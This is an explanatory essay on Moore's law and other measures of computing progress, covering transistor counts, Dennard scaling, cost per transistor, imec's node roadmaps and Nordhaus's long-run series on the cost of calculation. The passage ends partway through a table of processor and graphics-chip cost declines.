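# Moore's law and other measures of computing progress: transistors, cost per calculation, network capacity, cloud prices and the search for a general law

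## What Moore's law measures and what a forecaster needs

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s and co-founded Intel in 1968. It doesn't follow from any physical principle. Moore drew a line through a few points on a graph, the industry kept roughly to that line, and engineers, investors and economists came to use it for planning.

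Forecasters rarely need to know how many transistors a chip carries, though. They want to know how much computing a million dollars of hardware will do in 2030, how much computing capacity the world will have by then, or what a customer will pay for an hour of computing. For decades people have answered all three questions with Moore's law, although the answers differ.

### What Moore wrote

Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components (transistors, resistors, diodes, capacitors) it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But each added component is also another chance for a defect, and past some point the yield (the share of chips that work) falls so fast that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimizes this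 cost at about 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year, and at that pace it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth in components per chip. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let about 32 times as many components fit into a given area. Together these gave a 640-fold increase, but the trend required about 100 times more. Moore credited the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less space. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts about as tightly as anyone could, so he thought such designs could add little more. He expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of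 the decade. This revised rate is now known as Moore's law.

Whether the 1965 forecast came true depends on what it was a forecast of. Mollick (2006) calls it quite accurate. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calls it wrong, because Moore's 1975 example was a 16-kilobit memory that Intel soon withdrew. Moore later counted that chip as 32,000 components, one doubling short of the ten he had forecast, which is a good result for a line through five points. Tuomi's other complaint is harder to answer. The 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on the market. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, reasoned that costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip cannot be much bigger than the cheapest one. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and relying on it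 dropped cost from the law.

### How a count became a speed and then a price

Mollick traces how the law's meaning changed. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology coined the name, and Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, introduced it to general readers in 1977 through articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph but left the word "complex" out of the caption, so a plot of the most ambitious chips looked like a plot of all chips. By the early 1980s engineers were applying the law mainly to memory. Microprocessors, the chips that run programs, hold fewer transistors than memory chips and fell below the trend line, so people often graphed their speed instead, in millions of instructions per second. The slope looked similar, and people came to treat speed as part of the law.

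The popular figure of eighteen months came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who accounted for faster clocks as well as more components. Moore said, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." Tuomi lists three versions of the law that spread in the 1980s and 1990s: every eighteen months, the processing power of a chip doubles, computing power in general doubles, or the price of computing power halves.

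None of these follows from a count of transistors, though any of them might be true. Mollick's data include Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 without gaining a transistor. Tuomi gives an opposite example, Intel's Celeron, which went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998. All the added transistors were on-chip memory.

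For a long time the confusion did little harm because, as Moore explained in 1995, shrinking transistors improved speed, power use, reliability and cost all at once. A transistor count was then a fair proxy for those improvements. It became a much worse one around the early 2000s, when clock speeds stopped rising because chips could not shed the extra heat.

### Four quantities

Transistors per chip counts the transistors on one product, regardless of its cost. Performance per dollar is the computing speed, bandwidth or storage that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Capacity is the total computing, data transfer or storage that exists, or that is added in a period, regardless of cost. The price a user pays is the amount billed, which includes the seller's margin, tariffs and the effects of any shortage.

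Total computing capacity, performance per dollar and the number of transistors on the newest chips can change independently, as the price of a games console shows. Sony's PlayStation 5 cost $499.99 in the United States until August 2025, when the price rose to $549.99. It rose again to $649.99 in April 2026, as The Shortcut's *PS5 price increase takes place in April* and Fortune (2026) both reported. Buyers then paid 30% more for the same machine than before August 2025, so performance per dollar fell by about 23%, before a small correction for inflation. Each console sold still added to the world's stock of computing, and neither change depended on the number of transistors on the newest chips.

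Performance per dollar is especially easy to confuse with the price a user pays, since both involve dollars, but it depends on whose costs are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sales of AI chips, values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay for them, including Nvidia's margin. It values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they build the chips mostly to use themselves or rent out. As Epoch AI notes, this makes the Google and Amazon chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

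The right measure depends on the forecaster's question. A chip designer who wants to know how much will fit on the next product needs the transistor trend. A laboratory with a fixed budget needs performance per dollar. Anyone planning power stations for data centres needs capacity. A small firm deciding whether it can afford a service needs the price it will be charged, which may follow the other three measures only loosely.

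### The arithmetic of steady growth

Nearly every trend of this kind comes as a doubling time or an annual percentage, and converting between them takes one formula. If a quantity starts at X₀ and grows by the same fraction g every year, then after t years it stands at

X = X₀ × (1 + g)^t

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log X = log X₀ + t × log(1 + g), which is the equation of a straight line. This is why forecasters use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line there, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed. The doubling time T is the number of years for which (1 + g)^T = 2, so

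g = 2^(1/T) − 1

A doubling time of two years means growth of about 41% a year. Real data can follow such a trend for decades. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is a doubling every 2.03 years on average.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Yearly fall in unit cost, if cost halves in that time |
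|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 50% |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold | 37% |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 29% |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold | 21% |

The last column is there because the same change gives different percentages when expressed as a rise in performance per dollar and as a fall in cost. If a dollar buys 41% more computing, a unit of computing costs 29% less.

Small differences in the assumed doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts over decades. Tuomi started from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and applied the eighteen-month rule up to 2000. The result was about 1.4 billion transistors too high, since Intel's 2000 chip had 42 million. The two-year rule gives a result about 10 million too high.

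Moore's 1965 article projected two different rates. The number of components on a chip would double every year, while the cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, or halve about every eighteen months.

### Spending times performance per dollar

The quantities connect through a simple identity:

computing bought = spending × performance per dollar

The identity is true by definition, but using it requires a forecaster to say which factor is supposed to be growing. Because growth factors multiply, the numbers of doublings add.

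In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent about $3.8 billion (in 2025 dollars) on the AI chips tracked in Epoch AI's sales data. In the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $60 billion, 16 times as much. Over the same period the performance that an average dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold, so the computing bought per quarter rose about 40-fold. Roughly four of those doublings came from higher spending and one and a third from better performance per dollar. Applying Moore's two-year doubling to those eleven quarters would give a factor of 2.6, which is close to the rise in performance per dollar but about fifteen times too small for the computing bought.

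Chips can become more expensive and still offer better value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance.

The same check works on the computing used to train the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that this computing grows 5-fold a year, training costs 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2. The series cover different years, so the comparison is only rough, but it does show that most of the growth came from higher spending.

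The identity needs care in forecasting for two reasons. First, computing bought is a flow, while capacity in existence is a stock. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to add up years of purchases, subtract the chips that owners have retired, and allow for those not yet in use. Second, the two factors on the right-hand side affect each other. In 1995 Moore credited much of the industry's progress to a "fantastically elastic market", in which cheaper electronics kept finding new uses, so spending rose as costs fell. He also saw that spending has a ceiling. Semiconductors made up about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the trend of the time they would have reached 1% around 2005 and 10% around 2025. He concluded that revenue growth had to slow, and that the pace of the technology would increasingly depend on money.

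### One law or one instance

There remains a real disagreement about which trend deserves a forecaster's trust.

Some hold that Moore's law is the right guide if read properly. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* argues that economics is central to the law and that careless commentators leave it out. Intel's *Press Kit* describes transistor counts doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In September 2022, Jensen Huang of Nvidia pronounced the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel called it "alive and well". The Chip Letter suspects that loose definitions caused the disagreement. Moore's law is a useful guide because anyone can count transistors, the unit has stayed the same for half a century, and smaller transistors gave engineers a physical reason to expect the other improvements.

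The strict reading is also precise enough to be proved wrong, and some of its supporters think it no longer holds. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, treats Moore's law as a law of supply and demand, in which lower prices create new demand. After championing it for more than forty years, he declares it dead because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the density of transistors on it. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, likewise finds that cost per transistor on the most advanced chips stopped falling years ago and has now begun to rise.

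The other camp sees this as a problem for only one technology. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes Moore's law as the fifth technology to carry exponential growth in computing, after earlier ones including relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors, and expects another to follow. His chart measures calculations per second for a fixed sum of money because, as a speaker in a Stanford talk on the chart put it, "nobody buys transistors" (transcript in STVP, 2024). Telecom Review Americas argues that even if chips slow down, information processing keeps getting cheaper through networks, free software, and cloud computing, in which many customers share remote machines. An essayist in Edge's *Moore's Law* recalls hearing at the MIT Media Lab in 1988 that the number of computers connected to a machine would matter more than the number of transistors inside it.

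The wider claim is closer to what buyers care about, which is a strong point in its favour, but it is also much easier to defend against contrary evidence. If progress in chips slows, its defenders can point to networks, and if networks slow, to the cloud. Tuomi accused believers in Moore's law of this kind of flexible interpretation and selective use of data, and the criticism applies more strongly to a broader law. Kurzweil's chart plots the best machines of their day, so it shows little about what a typical buyer got. Kressel, writing for the OECD, doubts that any reliable general measure of progress is available, because computing systems differ so much in scale and function.

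The claim becomes testable when someone specifies a rate of improvement. The strong version has a single rate for all information technology. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil put the growth in power and price-performance at roughly a doubling every year. In the weaker version, the generalized Moore's law, the cost of each technology falls at its own constant rate. A rival, Wright's law, ties the fall in cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of to time. The weaker version is enough for a forecaster if each rate stays steady after it has been measured. The strong version would also let a forecaster use one technology's record to predict another's, but it fails if networks, cloud services and chips improve at persistently different rates.

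## Transistors per chip and cost per transistor

The transistor count was a fair guide to speed, power use and cost only while shrinking transistors improved all three together. That joint improvement depended on a particular piece of physics and ended while the count was still rising.

### Why shrinking once improved everything

A voltage on a transistor's control electrode, the gate, lets current flow through a channel and so turns the transistor on. Each switch fills or empties a tiny store of electric charge, which takes energy. A working transistor therefore draws power in proportion to

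C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wiring hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage in the same proportion, which is now called Dennard scaling. Each new generation of manufacturing (a "node") usually cut lengths by about 30%. A transistor then took up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so twice as many fitted on a chip of the same size. Capacitance also fell by 30%, and with a shorter channel and less charge to move, the transistor could switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so with voltage also down 30%, each transistor used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, as much power. Because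 the chip had twice as many transistors each using half the power, it ran no hotter than before.

Cost fell too. A chipmaker pays mainly for the area of silicon it processes, and each transistor now needed half as much.

Designers also used the extra transistors for more elaborate circuits. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, applies Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its transistor count. Doubling the transistors in each generation then raises performance by about 41%, and combining this with a 40% faster clock doubles it. Zhang puts the total gain for microprocessors at 1,000-fold in the twenty years before 2005, or a doubling every two years.

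### What broke in the mid-2000s

A transistor turns on only above a threshold voltage, so engineers had to keep lowering that threshold to run chips at ever lower voltages. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and current leaks through it while it is idle. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that Dennard's rules left out this leakage, and that by about 2006 it had set a minimum for the power each transistor needs.

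The formula above gives the consequences. This table shows how each quantity changes from one generation to the next.

| | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage stuck, clock still rising | Voltage stuck, clock constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a given area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat from a given area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

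Once the voltage stopped falling, faster clocks would have doubled the heat with every generation, and even at a constant clock speed the heat would have risen by 40% if all the transistors worked at once. Clock speeds levelled off at around 4 GHz, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk.

Designers turned to putting several complete processors, or cores, on one chip. Recent designs have 16, 32 or more, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Extra cores help only with work that a programmer can divide up, though. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

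1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program that is 90% parallel runs about 7.8 times as fast on 32 cores as on one, and no number of cores will make it more than 10 times as fast. Tom Conte, then president of the IEEE Computer Society, said in an interview quoted by HPCwire that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors that were "really not all that much better".

Specialized chips get around part of this problem by doing only work that divides well. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the main example, because most AI arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work, but only every 2.05 to 3.79 years for the 64-bit numbers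 that many scientists need. Nvidia got much of the gain from circuits built for a narrow job, such as the special units it introduced in 2017, which could each do 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

These gains cost more than earlier ones. Launch prices doubled about every five years. Nvidia's top 2025 chip costs almost five times as much as the best server processors from Intel and AMD and draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power. Performance per dollar therefore grew more slowly than performance.

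Because heat is the limit, energy per calculation matters as much as the number of transistors. It has fallen by a factor of more than a trillion since the 1940s, and Koomey's law once put the doubling time of energy efficiency at 1.57 years. The trend is now flattening as chips approach a floor that *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* places at about 100 femtojoules (0.1 trillionths of a joule) per operation for the present kind of transistor. The theoretical minimum is far lower. Today's chips use less than a million times that minimum, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), so there is room for better devices if someone can build them.

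### Whether the count itself has slowed

None of this stops the number of transistors from doubling every two years. Jonathan Koomey, for whom Koomey's law is named, has spent about two years with colleagues at MIT building a database to test whether it still does. MIT says the goal is the most comprehensive database of hardware chips, including central processors (CPUs), GPUs and more specialized types, and had planned to launch it by early 2025. Koomey showed the first results at an industry conference on October 16, 2026, and planned the official release for November (Koomey 2026, *What's next for computing?*).

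Koomey's graph plots the geometric mean of transistors per chip for CPUs in each year from 1975 to 2025. The geometric mean gives a few giant chips less weight than an ordinary mean would. For two chips with 1 billion and 100 billion transistors, the geometric mean is 10 billion and the ordinary mean is 50.5 billion. He fits a straight line to the whole period by least squares and compares it with a line that doubles every two years. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", but he doesn't give the fitted growth rate, so the size of the slowdown is less clear.

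A line fitted over fifty years can hide a recent slowdown because it gives only one average rate. Suppose that counts had doubled every two years until 2010 and every three years since. The average doubling time from 1975 to 2025 would still be 2.2 years, yet a chip in 2025 would hold less than a fifth of the transistors that the two-year rule predicts. The yearly means are better evidence of a recent slowdown than the slope of the line, but a year in which makers release many small, cheap processors pulls the mean down even if the best chips keep to the trend.

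For the same reason, Our World in Data can say that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century. If its 2021 figure were half as large, the average doubling time since 1971 would rise only from 2.03 to 2.12 years.

Zhang prefers to measure transistors per unit of area, because makers can raise the count per chip by using more silicon. That objection has become stronger since. Nvidia's chips had grown close to the largest size that circuit-printing machines can handle, and with its Blackwell generation in 2024 the company began joining several pieces of silicon, or dies, in one product. Two dies hold twice as many transistors as one, even if the transistors are no smaller.

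By Zhang's measure, density now takes more than three years to double. He proposes replacing the straight line on a logarithmic chart with a curve proportional to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. But on this curve, a doubling time of two years in 1975 would lengthen to only about 2.3 years by 2025, so the curve seems too mild for the slowdown he reports.

### What each transistor costs

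Cost per transistor needs its own series because the price of silicon can change too. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes it as an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × silicon area per transistor

Shrinking affects only the area per transistor. When each node halved that area and the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed about the same, a new node every three years cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and a new node every two years cut it by almost 30% a year.

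Higher yields and larger wafers helped keep the cost of processing constant. Chipmakers print many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the processing cost per unit of wafer area rose by about 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. Rising yields, meaning the share of chips that work, offset part of this increase. At a yield of 50%, there is one failed chip for every working one, while at 90% the cost of each failed chip is spread over nine working ones. The industry also moved periodically to larger wafers, which sharply lowered the cost per unit of area. The last such move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel had expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with its 22-nanometre node, but it introduced that node in 2012 without them.

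The area per transistor also fell by less than the expected 50% per node. Intel's figures, which Flamm analyses, imply an average fall of 38% per node between the 130- and 22-nanometre generations, mainly because the wiring in processors became more complicated. A 38% reduction still lowers the cost of a transistor if the cost of processing a given area rises by less than 61% per node.

On-chip memory makes it harder for a new node to lower the cost per transistor. According to Digital Trends, between 40% and 70% of a CPU's transistors belong to cache, fast memory that holds the data a processor is working on. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports that cache cells shrank steadily until about 2010 and have barely shrunk since, based on figures from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers. If half of a chip's area is cache,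 and a new node halves the area of everything else but doesn't shrink the cache, the chip shrinks by only a quarter. It then costs more to make if the processing cost per unit area rises by more than a third.

Experts disagree about whether cost per transistor is still falling on the newest chips. Hutcheson and Bajarin think it has stopped. Chris Hall of AMD told Digital Trends that every square millimetre of silicon is now "very expensive" and that the company can't afford to keep doubling. Intel says the cost is still falling. In 2015 it published a breakdown of its cost per transistor, but gave every figure relative to the 130-nanometre node, so outsiders could not check the underlying costs. Flamm examined prices instead, and found slower declines for memory chips, custom chips made by contract manufacturers and Intel's microprocessors. The evidence against a slowdown came mostly from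 Intel's microprocessors, and he gives economic reasons why their prices might behave differently from those of other chips.

Part of the disagreement is about whose cost to measure. Intel was describing what it spends to make a transistor in its own factories. A company that designs chips and has a contract manufacturer make them pays a price that includes the manufacturer's profit, and that price can rise even while manufacturing gets cheaper. It is the relevant price for forecasting what AI hardware will cost, because Nvidia and most of its rivals buy their chips this way.

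### How imec's roadmap redefines the law

The 2026 edition of imec's roadmap of expected nodes shows how little ordinary shrinking the industry still counts on. Node names don't help in measuring this shrinking because, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) points out, nothing on a "2-nanometre" chip measures 2 nanometres. The meaningful numbers are the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and the height of a standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers use to build logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives a good idea of how much area a logic circuit needs.

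| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

The pitch hardly changes, so nearly all the gain in density has to come from shorter cells. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that the pitch reaches 42 nanometres around 2030 and stays there for about five years. Logic density rises about 3.2-fold over the twelve years from N2 to A3, doubling roughly every seven years. Doubling every two years would give a 64-fold increase over the same period.

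From N2 to A14 the cell area falls by 18%, so a logic transistor gets cheaper only if the cost of processing a given area rises by less than about 22%. For a chip with half its area in cache that doesn't shrink, the limit is about 10%. Imec expects chipmakers to start using a new, more expensive generation of lithography machines at A14. Hutcheson and Bajarin therefore seem right about cost, at least for the newest nodes.

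Imec's answer is to build upward. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, the two types of transistor used in logic circuits sit one above the other instead of side by side, which Mujtaba reports would raise density 1.6 to 1.8 times over the previous design. Imec also proposes CMOS 2.0, in which a chip becomes a stack of layers, with the most advanced and expensive process reserved for dense logic and cheaper processes used for cache and other parts. Luc Van den hove, imec's previous chief executive, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* that "we need to scale the system in all dimensions." AMD already stacks extra cache on some of its processors.

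These ideas are at different stages of commercial development. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip uses stacked logic blocks to fit 53.5% more transistors into a given area, or 238 million per square millimetre, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). CFETs are still in the laboratory, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has shown a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors. According to Chen's *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (2026), IBM announced its own stacked design, Nanostack, in June 2026 and said it would allow at least another decade of scaling.

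Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes this change of emphasis as a redefinition of Moore's law. Imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* calls the law "evolving". The new definition is sensible for a chip designer short of space, but it is a poor substitute for the old one for a forecaster interested in cost. A second layer of transistors doubles the number above each patch of silicon but also adds to the manufacturing cost, so density can rise a good deal while the cost per transistor barely changes.

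### A law that firms planned by

Many people in the industry think the transistor count kept to a straight line for so long because firms treated the line as a schedule. In *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016), Holt, then Intel's head of manufacturing, called the law the industry's guiding principle for fifty years. A new node requires new printing machines, materials and design software, all from different companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* treats the law as a way of organizing an industry and its suppliers, and hence as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

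Flamm's history offers something close to a test of whether a shared roadmap can speed up progress. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a shared roadmap explicitly to speed this up, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Nodes then arrived every two years for more than a decade. The last official roadmap, which was incomplete, came out in 2012, around the time Intel and others reportedly withdrew. The two-year rhythm ended in 2014, and Intel's next node took about four years.

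That sequence fits the theory that coordination set the pace, but competition could also explain the speed-up. By around 1990 Intel had fallen two to three years behind the makers of memory chips, and it was adopting a new node every two years to catch up, which it did in 1997. The slowdown is even weaker evidence for the theory. Firms may have left the roadmap because the next steps were becoming too difficult and expensive, in which case the end of coordination was a symptom of the slowdown rather than its cause. Intel also still had its own two-year target, named "tick-tock" in 2007, and dropped it in its 2016 annual report, after the delays had begun.

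If the industry was working to a schedule, the smoothness of the historical line is weaker evidence about the future than it appears. Firms kept to the line partly by spending more whenever the work became harder, and transistor counts don't reflect that extra spending. Such a trend can hold for decades and then break within one or two product generations, once customers won't pay enough to cover the next step. A forecast that extends the line therefore depends on whether firms still intend to keep to it and can afford to.

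The dates in imec's published roadmaps have been slipping. An earlier roadmap put the 0.2-nanometre node in 2036, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. A later one moved it to 2039, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039*, and the May 2026 edition puts it around 2041. In mid-2026 imec expected the first CFETs in about 2033, but by November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, had put the date at 2036. Anyone who uses these dates in a forecast should probably add a few years to them.

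## The cost of a calculation

Economists can measure computing progress without counting transistors, by tracking the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of arithmetic. People paid clerks to do arithmetic long before chips existed, so a record of this cost can begin well before Moore's law.

### Putting clerks and computers on one scale

The Yale economist William Nordhaus built the longest such series. He first published it in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). The version in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices and runs to 2006. He measures computer power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

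No single test suits both a bookkeeper and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several end to end. Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, and for these he compared addition times. A 1909 booklet from Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, shows what a clerk could add up by hand in nine minutes and by machine in a minute and a half, a six-fold gain. To bring in machines that also multiply and store numbers, he used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

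computer power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket estimates how much information each operation handles. (A word is the string of binary digits that a machine treats as one number.) The second bracket is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the person with the pencil, this is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. For computers from the war until about 1975, he used a more detailed formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. For later ones he used benchmarks, which time a computer on real programs such as file compression, chess and fluid dynamics.

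An index pieced together like this could accumulate a large error over a trillion-fold change. To check, a colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The index had given a close figure, 410 billion.

That check covers only adding and multiplying, but machines also differ in what they can do. Nordhaus's 2002 version of the paper describes the tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 US census. In a test it processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours, far faster than any other method, but it could only count. He thinks such differences make his index understate progress, because in 1900 no amount of money could buy most of what a modern computer does.

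To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus assumed that each machine cost 10% of its price a year in interest and 10% in depreciation, and that it ran for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. The figures before 1945 are rough. Estimates of the same early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

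### When the fast decline began

Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion-fold, almost entirely from the 1940s onward. The typical device of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person with a pencil, at a fifth of the cost. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan at a contest in Tokyo, adding 50 numbers in 75 seconds while the American took 120.

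Nordhaus used a statistical test to find the year the trend changed. The best fit was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. He gives his rates as logarithmic percentages, in which a fall of 69% a year means cost halves each year, so the table also shows them in ordinary terms.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
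| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years |

At these rates, the cost of a calculation fell about 6,000-fold between 1945 and 1965, the year of Moore's first article. Computers ran on vacuum tubes and then on separate transistors for most of that time. Cost halved about 41 times between 1945 and 2006, and about 13 of those halvings came before 1965.

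Moore's law therefore cannot have started the decline. At first the law didn't speed up the decline either, since cost fell by about 35% a year in the twenty years before 1965 and by about 25% a year in the twenty years after. It better explains the decline after 1985, when nearly everyone was buying microprocessors. But between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied, partly because smaller transistors allowed faster clocks. Denser chips probably became the main cause of a decline that other technologies had begun.

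The switch from tubes to transistors barely shows in the table. This fits Kurzweil's picture of one technology taking over from another, but only from the 1940s on, because mechanical calculators improved for decades with almost no effect on the trend. The table also gives forecasters reason for caution, because the yearly fall in cost ranged from 19% to 52%, each rate lasted about a decade, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown he found in the 1960s and 1970s. It is harder to tell whether the long trend is accelerating, and the answer depends heavily on where the series starts.

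The US government's price index for personal computers fell only about half as fast as his estimate in the 1990s and early 2000s. That index is hedonic, meaning that it uses regression to separate changes in price from changes in a product's characteristics. The characteristics it used were mostly components rather than measured performance. The price of a computer also covered more than calculation. In late 2005 an $809 Dell computer contained a processor priced at $218, and most of the other parts were probably not getting cheaper as quickly. So a household's computer bill can fall far more slowly than the cost of a calculation.

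Nordhaus's later update, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), put the average decline in the cost of a calculation from 1940 to 2014 at 53% a year in logarithmic terms, or about 41% as an ordinary percentage. He saw signs that chip improvement had slowed over the period's last decade, but thought that cloud computing, parallel machines and better software had made up for the slowdown in many uses.

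### After chip scaling slowed

Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, economists at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, examined that slowdown in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth had weakened in rich countries since the mid-2000s. They kept the engineering approach, treating processors, graphics chips and rented cloud machines as different ways of supplying one product, computation.

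For ordinary processors they used the SPEC benchmarks, which are replaced every few years, and linked each version to the next through machines tested on both. A Cisco server, for example, scored 9.86 on one of the 2017 tests and 83 on its 2006 equivalent, so a machine with twice its 2017 score counts as 166 on the older scale. SPEC gives separate scores for integer and floating-point arithmetic (whole numbers and numbers with fractional parts). For each, a "speed" score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores mostly raise the rate score.

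The study matched these scores to chip prices from hobbyist databases and archived web pages, then estimated an average rate of change in cost for each of three periods. It reports the averages for processors as declines of 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4% a year, but those numbers are base-10 logarithms. The table gives the ordinary yearly changes in cost.

| Period | Processors, many tasks at once | Processors, one task at a time | Processors, average | Graphics chips |
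|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 44–45% fall | 22–30% fall | 36% fall | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 21–22% fall | 13–17% fall | 19% fall | 28% fall (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 9–11% fall | from a 5% fall to a 15% rise | 3% fall | 17% fall |

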